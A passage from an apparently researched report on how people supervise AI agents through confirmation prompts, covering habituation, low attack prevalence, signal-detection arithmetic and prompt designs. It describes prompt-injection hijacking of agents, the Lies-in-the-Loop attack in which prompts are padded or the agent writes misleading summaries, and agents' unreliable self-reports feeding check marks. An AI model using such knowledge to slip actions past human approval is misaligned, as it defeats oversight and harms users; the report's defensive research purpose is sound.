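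The timing of those requests would also help explain a decline. If people habituate to agent prompts as they did to warnings in the warning studies, they should catch more of them on Monday morning than on Friday afternoon, because attention partly recovers during a break. A weekend shouldn't make much difference if users have learned to trust the agent instead.

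## How does the rarity of attacks change the detection rate?

Users who learn that an agent's requests are nearly always legitimate have good reason to refuse fewer of them. This could cut detection sharply even if they still read every prompt. Suppose reviewers in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues became so reluctant to refuse that they turned down only 1% of legitimate requests. They would then catch about 14% of hijacked actions with the conventional prompt instead of 45%, and about 29% with the ledger instead of 76%.

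These figures are calculated, because half of the requests in that study were malicious and nobody has rerun it with rare attacks. People who search images for rare targets become more reluctant to report one by about this much. Experiments with rare phishing emails have had conflicting results.

### How the refusal threshold works

Signal detection theory assumes that each request gives the user some impression of how suspicious it is. Hijacked requests look more suspicious on average, but some honest requests look more suspicious than some hijacked ones. If the impressions from each kind of request follow a bell curve of the same width, the sensitivity d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. The refusal threshold is the level of suspicion above which the user refuses.

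A user who raises the threshold refuses fewer requests of both kinds. The distance between the curves stays the same, because the requests look as they did before and the user reads them equally well. So the formula for sensitivity can be rearranged to give the detection rate:

z(detection rate) = d′ + z(false refusal rate)

Once we know d′, we can choose any false refusal rate and calculate the detection rate that goes with it. Here is the calculation for 1%:

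| | Conventional prompt | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate in the study | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| False refusal rate in the study | 8.3% | 14.2% |
| z(detection rate) | −0.126 | 0.701 |
| z(false refusal rate) | −1.383 | −1.073 |
| d′ (first z minus second) | 1.257 | 1.774 |
| z(1%) | −2.326 | −2.326 |
| d′ + z(1%) | −1.069 | −0.552 |
| New detection rate | 14% | 29% |

The 1% is an assumption, and real use suggests higher rates. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. If nearly all of those prompts were legitimate, users refused at most about 7% of legitimate requests by the first figure and 3% by the second.

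The calculation also pools the decisions of 20 people per screen as if one person had made them all, although some people are surely more willing to refuse than others. It assumes that both curves have the same width, but hijacked requests may vary more than legitimate ones, since some are blatant and others show almost no sign of hijacking. If the curve for hijacked requests were one and a half times as wide, detection with the conventional prompt would fall to about 23% instead of 14%.

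However, that extra 9% would all be blatant cases. Users would still catch only 1% of the hijacked requests that look identical to legitimate ones.

### Where a sensible user would set it

Raising the threshold when attacks are rare can be a reasonable decision. A user who wants to minimize the total cost of mistakes should refuse a request only if a hijacked request is at least β times as likely as a legitimate one to give that impression, where

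β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false refusal)/(cost of an unsafe approval)

and p is the prevalence. If one request in 1,000 is hijacked, the first fraction is 999. When an unsafe approval is 100 times as costly as a false refusal, β is about 10. With the sensitivity of the conventional prompt, the best this user can do is to refuse 0.7% of legitimate requests and catch 11% of the hijacked ones. Refusing more often would cost more in lost work than it saved.

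How often the user should refuse depends heavily on the stakes. If approving an unsafe action is 999 times as harmful as refusing a legitimate one, β is 1, and the user should refuse 26% of legitimate requests to catch 74% of attacks. Few people would tolerate that refusal rate for long, but it might make sense for payments.

Real users don't calculate like this. *Many phish in the 𝒞*, a paper that models how people decide about emails, points out that if they did, a phishing campaign's success would depend almost entirely on costs and benefits that the attacker can't control. In practice, attackers succeed by imitating the normal flow of work, which leads people to respond out of routine. The formula is therefore a benchmark for a careful user, and someone who clicks through prompts by habit could do worse without saving any more work.

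### Rare targets in visual search

The best evidence that people raise their threshold comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray image of luggage. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared people's performance when about half of the images contained a target with their performance when few did, most often between 2% and 5%.

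People's threshold was 1.80 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). These standard deviations measure how much people's scores vary and are not the units of d′. Sensitivity differed by only 0.13 standard deviations, and the interval (−0.11 to 0.37) includes zero. Radiologists and airport security officers showed no reliable difference from novices.

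Miss rates are easier to apply to agents. According to Caruso and colleagues, experiments have raised them from 10% to between 30% and 40% just by making targets rare. If the whole increase came from the threshold, it moved by between 0.76 and 1.03 in units of d′. The same movement in the approval study would give these results:

| | Detection rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 12% to 19% | 0.8% to 1.6% |
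| Ledger | 37% to 48% | 1.8% to 3.4% |

For the conventional prompt, then, the assumed 1% is about what visual search would predict. For the ledger, it is somewhat pessimistic.

The true shift could be smaller than the published average. Small studies found larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when small studies with unexciting results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments more likely explain this. They identified roughly 140 suitable comparisons but could get usable data for fewer than half.

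A leading theory of visual search includes a second threshold, for how long a person looks before deciding that nothing is there. A one-line prompt takes no searching, but a long log of the agent's steps does. A user who gives up on the log sooner will see less evidence, so their sensitivity will fall along with their readiness to refuse.

### Rare phishing emails

In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) tested the effect with email. Participants did simulated clerical work on 300 messages that involved sensitive personal information, and attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. They could download attachments, upload their own and reply, or report a message as suspicious. According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), the participants had a short training first and knew the study was about phishing, but not how common the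 attacks were.

Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1% than at the higher rates. But the sample was small: the survey reports 30 students, and Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) gives 33. Each person in the 1% group faced only three attacks, so if the groups were about equal in size, that group's result depends on roughly 30 emails.

A later master's thesis, Wei's *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection* (2023), failed to replicate the finding. It used real emails, and more of them, with phishing at 1%, 3%, 5% or 20%. The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity, threshold or miss rate. But people in the 1% group again saw very few attacks, so their individual miss rates are imprecise, and the result doesn't prove that rarity has no effect.

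*So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021) found a different effect in one of its three experiments, where low prevalence reduced sensitivity, making people worse at telling phishing from legitimate email. If that also happens with confirmation prompts, the 14% and 29% are too high, because they assume a constant d′. However, participants detected phishing at close to chance levels in all three experiments, so their sensitivity could not fall much further.

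The email experiments may also have missed part of the shift because they started at too low a rate. Visual search experiments usually compare rare targets with a rate of about 50%, while Wei's highest rate was 20%. Caruso and colleagues found that the shift in threshold grew roughly linearly with the gap in prevalence. If the same holds for email, going from 20% to 1% would produce only about 40% of the shift from 50% to 1%.

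Whether accuracy falls linearly or logarithmically with prevalence matters even more for agents, where attacks may be far rarer than 1%. If the decline is linear, going from 1% to 0.1% changes accuracy almost not at all, because the difference in prevalence is less than one percentage point. Sawyer and Hancock instead describe a logarithmic decline, in which each tenfold drop in prevalence lowers accuracy by about the same amount. Few of the visual search comparisons tested prevalence below 1%, so they can't show which pattern holds there.

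### Filters that make attacks rarer

Sawyer and Hancock call one consequence of their result a "prevalence paradox". When software blocks more attacks, the person sees fewer of them and becomes worse at catching those that get through. Agent products that use a classifier or safety training to block attacks before asking the user to confirm an action could have the same problem.

Filtering is still worthwhile. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are hijacked and users catch 45% of them, so 55 attacks succeed. If a filter then removes 90 of the 100, and users, now less wary, catch only 14% of the remaining ten, eight or nine attacks succeed. The filter has cut successful attacks by about 84%, a little less than the 90% one would expect if users still caught 45% of the attacks that got past it.

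An attacker might also exploit the effect by attacking rarely. This seems more useful against one closely watched target than against thousands of users, since every attack the attacker holds back is a lost opportunity.

### What people learn from their own decisions

Rarity can only affect people who have some idea of how rare attacks are, and they get that idea partly from feedback. In the visual search studies, the threshold shift was almost one standard deviation larger when participants learned after every decision whether they had been right (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 1.86). They mostly learned that there had been no target, which presumably taught them not to expect one.

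Without feedback, the effect can shrink or reverse. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of how security professionals check identity documents, describes an experiment by Levari and colleagues in which people widened their category of blue when blue dots became rare, and started calling purplish dots blue. In the document study itself, explicit feedback shifted participants' thresholds. *You shall not pass*, a related study of fake IDs, also found that feedback affected the threshold. When mismatched faces were rare, participants accepted more of them as matches, with comparatively high confidence.

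Agent users get lopsided feedback. They quickly learn when they have refused a legitimate request, because the agent stops or asks what to do instead, but they may never learn that they approved a hijacked transfer. Since users see only refusals cause trouble, this feedback should raise their threshold for refusing at least as much as accurate feedback would, though nobody has tested this with agents.

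Early experience may also have a lasting effect. In *When one graph judgment leads to another*, people judged whether graphs showed that a treatment had worked. Varying how often the early graphs showed an effect strongly influenced how readily people saw one in later graphs, where the true rate was always 50%. A user whose first few hundred prompts were harmless might likewise be slow to adjust when attackers start targeting the agent.

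The same persistence could help users. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which a short block with frequent targets and feedback kept people's threshold lower in later blocks where targets were rare. Training with frequent phishing emails may help too. Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2019) trained people on sets in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the emails were phishing, and tested them before and after on sets with 20%. In *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training*, Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) reported later experiments in which more frequent phishing during training made people more sensitive to it and also affected their threshold. Those were laboratory tests, and phishing training has tended to carry over poorly to everyday work.

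Just telling people how common attacks are seems to have less effect. Canfield and colleagues told some participants what share of the emails was phishing, but this and some other changes to the task made little difference.

### One useful refusal in 186

Because of the base-rate effect, a smaller share of users' refusals would be correct when attacks are rare, even if rarity didn't change how users decide.

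Take 1,000 requests, one of them hijacked, and a user who decides exactly as people with the conventional prompt did. On average, the user refuses 0.45 hijacked requests and 8.33% of the 999 legitimate ones, which is 83.25. So

0.45 / (0.45 + 83.25) = 1/186

and only about one refusal in 186 stops an attack. In the approval study, 54 of the 64 refusals with this prompt were correct, or 84%. The detection rate and the false refusal rate are the same in both calculations. Only the prevalence is different.

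The ledger doesn't help here, because its users refused more requests of both kinds. Raising the threshold does:

| Legitimate requests refused | Detection, conventional prompt | Refusals per attack stopped | Detection, ledger | Refusals per attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 45% | 186 | 76% | 188 |
| 3% | 27% | 114 | 46% | 66 |
| 1% | 14% | 71 | 29% | 35 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 31 | 9% | 12 |

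Users who refuse less often will therefore see what looks like improvement, because the agent stops less often and a larger share of their refusals is justified. Their detection rate falls, as the detection columns show, but they can't observe this because they don't know which of the actions they approved were hijacked.

At 50 prompts a day, a user with the conventional prompt's rates would refuse about four legitimate requests every working day and stop one attack roughly every nine weeks. The user might not recognize that they had stopped an attack, and would then remember it as another interruption. All 186 refusals can then seem pointless, and continuing to make them would take unusual discipline.

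People may not foresee this when they choose how cautious an agent should be. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026) asked participants how much they would pay for warnings of a bad event whose probability they knew. When the event was unlikely, participants didn't lower their offers enough to account for the cost of extra false alarms. Their choices best fit a rule of thumb that treats false alarms and missed events as the same kind of error. The experiment didn't measure how long people would heed warnings, but a user who makes the same mistake could turn on approval for every action, expecting to tolerate the interruptions, and turn it off after a week of refusing harmless requests.

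## Which prompt designs raise detection, and what do they cost?

Detection has improved most so far when people are shown evidence that an ordinary confirmation prompt leaves out. For users who have stopped reading prompts, the longest-lasting fix in experiments is to make them work with the key detail, for example by retyping it. Both approaches take time, and one interface that sped up review also left people more confident in their judgment when they missed an error.

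### Missing and scattered evidence

Reviewers in the study by Hossain and colleagues approved fewer hijacked actions when they had a full log, but took more than twice as long to decide. Much of that time presumably goes into finding the steps that matter. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to make those steps easier to find in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Their agent, Magentic-UI, browses the web and leaves a trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots. The agent's errors were ordinary mistakes, not the result of an attack.

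People easily overlooked such mistakes in the first study. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

For the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions. A short text linked its claims to screenshots. A specification listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a check mark for each requirement met. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design had its own tasks, which may explain part of the difference. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Users could also approve hijacked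 actions for this reason, since opening a vendor's note, building a file and sending it to the auditor seems like a reasonable process.

In the third study, participants compared the standard trace with a new interface that linked the specification to the relevant steps. Each person judged four answers with each interface, half of them wrong:

| | Standard trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
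| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a correct answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, but the two extra correct judgments were both about answers that were right, so people caught the same number of errors as before. These counts are calculated from the published percentages and average ratings.

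Users caught the errors about 41 seconds faster, a difference of 0.65 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.54 standard deviations faster to 0.12 slower, so the difference could be due to chance. Users' confidence about the errors they missed increased by 0.85 standard deviations, with an interval (0.01 to 1.88) that barely excludes zero.

The confidence ratings also became less useful. With the standard trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so their doubt was a good reason to check again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure in both cases.

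Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed. The researchers had based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark. The ledger that Hossain and colleagues tested showed no verdicts, and its users' confidence matched their accuracy better than log users' confidence did. The two studies' tasks differed too much to show that the verdicts caused the contrast. But a verdict based on a hijacked agent's account would be especially bad to show next to an approval button.

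### Wording an attacker can influence

An attacker who controls what the agent reads may also be able to influence how the prompt describes the action. *The Verifiable Action Card* discusses an attack called Lies-in-the-Loop, in which the attacker pads the prompt with harmless text, pushes the dangerous part out of view, or gets the agent to write a misleading summary. A web page can also label a button "Save draft" when clicking it sends the message, and a prompt that repeats the label will mislead the user.

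The proposed remedy is to have trusted software write the prompt from the action itself. For a browser agent, this works as follows:

1. The browser reads the destination, recipient, amount and file from the form the agent is about to submit, and ignores the button's label and the agent's description.
2. It checks whether those values came from the user's instruction or from a web page.
3. It shows them in its own frame, which the page can't cover or restyle, and treats anything other than an explicit approval as a refusal.
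4. Just before the action runs, it checks that the action is still the one the user approved.

The last step matters because a page can change after the user has read the prompt. Without it, the user could approve a payment to one account and the agent could then submit a payment to another.

*Approve What, Exactly?* tested prompts of this kind in October 2026, but its approvers were all simulations or language models, so its results are not evidence about people.

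The closest evidence from human participants comes from the banks' text messages, which showed the transfer as the bank had received it. They still missed many altered account numbers, especially when only one digit had changed.

The approval study gives a rough idea of the tradeoff. Adding the exact arguments cut unsafe approvals by about 12 percentage points, but decisions took seven seconds longer and false refusals rose slightly. However, the study tested whether more detail helps, not whether people can recognize a dishonest description.

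Accurate text also doesn't help users detect a hijacked action that still looks right, such as the malicious `cargo build` or the transfer of report.csv.

### Prompts people no longer read

Users who click without looking miss even a visible wrong detail. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested ways to draw people's eyes to the decisive field of a dialog. The researchers recruited people online to review games, without telling them the study was about security. They secretly ran the third game's website, which asked visitors to install Microsoft's Silverlight plugin. For some participants, the dialog gave the publisher as "Miicr0s0ft Corporation".

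This resembles a local violation, because the evidence was on the screen and nobody had told participants to look for it. The researchers compared an ordinary dialog with several alternatives:

- A yellow highlight moved from the install option to the publisher's name over two seconds.
- The name appeared letter by letter over four seconds.
- Participants had to move the mouse across the name.
- They had to retype the name, with pasting disabled.
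- A small pop-up asked them to look at the name.
- The name appeared in yellow on black, with no delay.

All but the last could block the install option until the participant had waited or done what the dialog asked. Participants could always close the dialog immediately, so only the risky choice took longer.

The researchers' preferred designs cut the share of people who chose the less safe option by up to half. The effects were similar in size in a second, smaller experiment, in which a game requested access to all files.

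People may also make fewer risky choices because they refuse everything more often. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues mention that their earlier redesign of security warnings made people respond to them more but didn't help people distinguish high risks from low ones.

The third experiment tested habituation. Participants saw the same dialog many times with nothing useful in the highlighted field, before it changed to show information they needed. People with the preferred designs were two to three times as likely to notice the change the first time it appeared.

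Every group in that experiment had gone through the repetitions, so it couldn't show how much the repetitions had reduced attention. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 replication by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups that saw fewer repetitions. With the ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share of people who responded to the change to about a third. Some of the attention-directing designs also became less effective, but the two that made people interact with the field itself did not.

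Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands. If designs like these doubled or tripled detection in ordinary agent use, that rate would rise to between 27% and 41%. This is only an illustration, since the testers were doing a different task and some had seen few prompts, but it suggests that users could still approve most dangerous commands even after a large relative improvement.

These designs also require the software to identify which field matters. In the report.csv case, retyping the auditor's address would draw attention to a correct detail. Even if a payment prompt makes the user retype the recipient's account number, a user who copies an altered number will still approve the payment unless they compare it with the invoice.

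Designers can change a warning's appearance without knowing which field is decisive. In brain-imaging research by Anderson, Vance and colleagues, people's response to a warning weakened less when its appearance changed. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and Wogalter in which a new design made people more alert, but habituation came back when the old design returned. Since habits can carry over between dialogs that look alike, a request to send data should probably look different from a request to run a test.

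Constantly changing the layout slows users down, though, because they can check a recipient quickly when it always appears in the same place. Varying the color or frame but keeping the fields in place would avoid this problem, although nobody seems to have tested that approach with agents.

### Questions before approval

Software can also require users to show they understand a request before they approve it. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists 73 designs that deliberately slow people down, including one that withholds AI-written code until the user answers questions about the highlighted parts.

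*Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the hacker conference DEF CON 34, describes a pilot study that applies the idea to agent approval in high-school computer science classes. The study compares an ordinary confirmation prompt with two alternatives. In one, the user types a prediction of the agent's next action before approving it. In the other, the agent writes the verification question. Some of the agent's actions contain planted faults, such as a changed parameter, a missing side effect or a misleading summary. The study rightly counts both how often students catch the faults and how often they flag clean requests. The published abstracts give no results.

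Asking users to predict the agent's next action should help most when the agent proposes something they never asked for. Someone who types "match the invoices" and then sees a request to send email can see that the two conflict. But in the invoice example, the user would predict an email to the auditor and the prompt would confirm it, perhaps making them more confident. Asking "What does this file contain?" would work better there because the user would have to open the file to answer.

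It also matters who writes the question, because a hijacked agent could ask whether the auditor's address is correct without mentioning the file's contents. Sabri's study tests whether agent-written questions create a new way to attack the user. Until there are results, it seems safer to have trusted software write the questions.

### When should the agent ask?

Every design described so far makes the user spend longer on each prompt, so the number of prompts matters. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model for deciding when an agent should stop for confirmation.

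In an initial study, eight people each supervised agents on five tasks. When the final result looked wrong, participants usually went back to the beginning, searched for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Checking only at the end therefore takes a lot of time when an early step goes wrong. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of being right, all ten are right only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Checking every step avoids long repairs but removes much of the benefit of having an agent.

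Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the software is considering step j for the next check. The model calculates the expected time to finish the task as

T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

where the sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. C is the time the user needs for the check. D is the time to find the first error, F the time to explain the correction, and R the time for the agent to redo the steps from m to j. V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end of the task. The software starts at the last step and works backward, choosing the next check that minimizes T at each point.

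The probability that the first error is at m comes from the reliability of each step:

P(first error at m) = pᵢ₊₁ × … × pₘ₋₁ × (1 − pₘ)

Less reliable steps and expensive repairs therefore favor earlier checks.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. Scheduled checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. Tasks with an early error took about 29% less time, those with an error in the middle about 2% less, and those with a late error 4.5% more. Thirty-nine participants preferred the scheduled checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

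This is good evidence that people will accept well-timed interruptions, but it isn't evidence that fewer prompts keep them attentive, because participants got more prompts under the schedule than under the baseline. They also had good reason to look closely, since six of their seven tasks contained an error.

The model was built for ordinary errors, and several of its assumptions fail when there is an attacker. It gives reliable steps fewer checks, but planted text can make a normally reliable step, such as sending an email, harmful. It assumes that users who check will recognize an error, but people often fail to recognize a hijacked action. It also assumes the agent can fix every mistake by redoing the step, so it would allow a check to come after report.csv had already been sent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that failures can do harm beyond lost time, and suggest mandatory checks for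 high-stakes actions.

One way to adapt the idea to attacks is to include the harm. A prompt before an action is then worth showing if

prevalence × detection rate × harm > time to answer + false refusal rate × cost of a false refusal

Suppose one request in 1,000 is hijacked and a false refusal wastes five minutes of the user's time. Based on the approval study's results for the conventional prompt, each prompt then takes up about 41 seconds of the user's time on average. To justify showing the prompt, an unsafe approval would have to do harm equivalent to losing about 25 hours of that time. Leaking a client's records could easily do that much harm, but most damage to a scratch file would not.

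If a hijacked action looks identical to a legitimate one, users will refuse it only as often as they refuse legitimate actions (8.3% of the time), and the harm would have to be equivalent to almost 140 hours to justify asking. For such actions, adding evidence to the prompt or restricting what the agent can do usually makes more sense than continuing to ask.

### Does friction make people switch prompts off?

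The main objection to slower, more demanding prompts is that users will stop using them. Zhong and colleagues conclude from their collection of damage reports that excessive, uninformative prompts lead users to always allow actions. Many Claude Code sessions start without permission prompts, which also supports the objection.

Neither source compares prompt designs, so we don't know how many more users would turn off a prompt that took 20 seconds longer. The ledger raised detection from 45% to 76%, but if its extra effort led people to turn off 41% of the prompts they would otherwise have answered, they would stop no more attacks than with the conventional prompt (0.59 × 76% ≈ 45%).

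The usual proposal is to show fewer, more meaningful prompts. Wang and colleagues describe several ways to do this. The user can approve a whole plan instead of each step, or the software can let actions run without asking as long as they stay inside a sandbox. Anthropic reports that the second method reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Software could also ask only when it judges an action risky, but Wang and colleagues found no production system that did so as of April 2026. Claude Code's automatic review has since come close, though it mostly blocks suspicious actions rather than asking the user about them.

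Cutting the number of prompts by 84% would free a lot of time for better ones. Fifty conventional prompts a day take almost 14 minutes at the median time from the approval study. The eight that remain after the cut would take less than five minutes with the ledger.

Removing safe requests also makes attacks more common among those that remain. If one request in 1,000 is hijacked and the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones, one in 160 of the remaining requests is hijacked. At the conventional prompt's error rates, about one refusal in 30 would then stop an attack, up from one in 186. Users would have more reason to take the prompts seriously, provided the hijacked action still triggers one. Sending report.csv to the auditor should trigger a prompt because the file leaves the sandbox. A malicious `cargo build` might run without a prompt, but a properly configured sandbox would keep it away from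 the user's login key.

The evidence that people would pay more attention is mixed. The 2014 replication supports this most directly, but it used an artificial task with one repeated dialog.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough to raise detection. In Yan's experiment, self-written rules and automatic review both did so, but neither led people to refuse more of the overreach they were still asked about. The sessions were probably too short for much habituation, though, so fewer prompts had little chance to help. Researchers still need to run a study lasting several weeks in which one group sees every prompt, another sees only the riskier ones, and both encounter the same planted hijacked actions.
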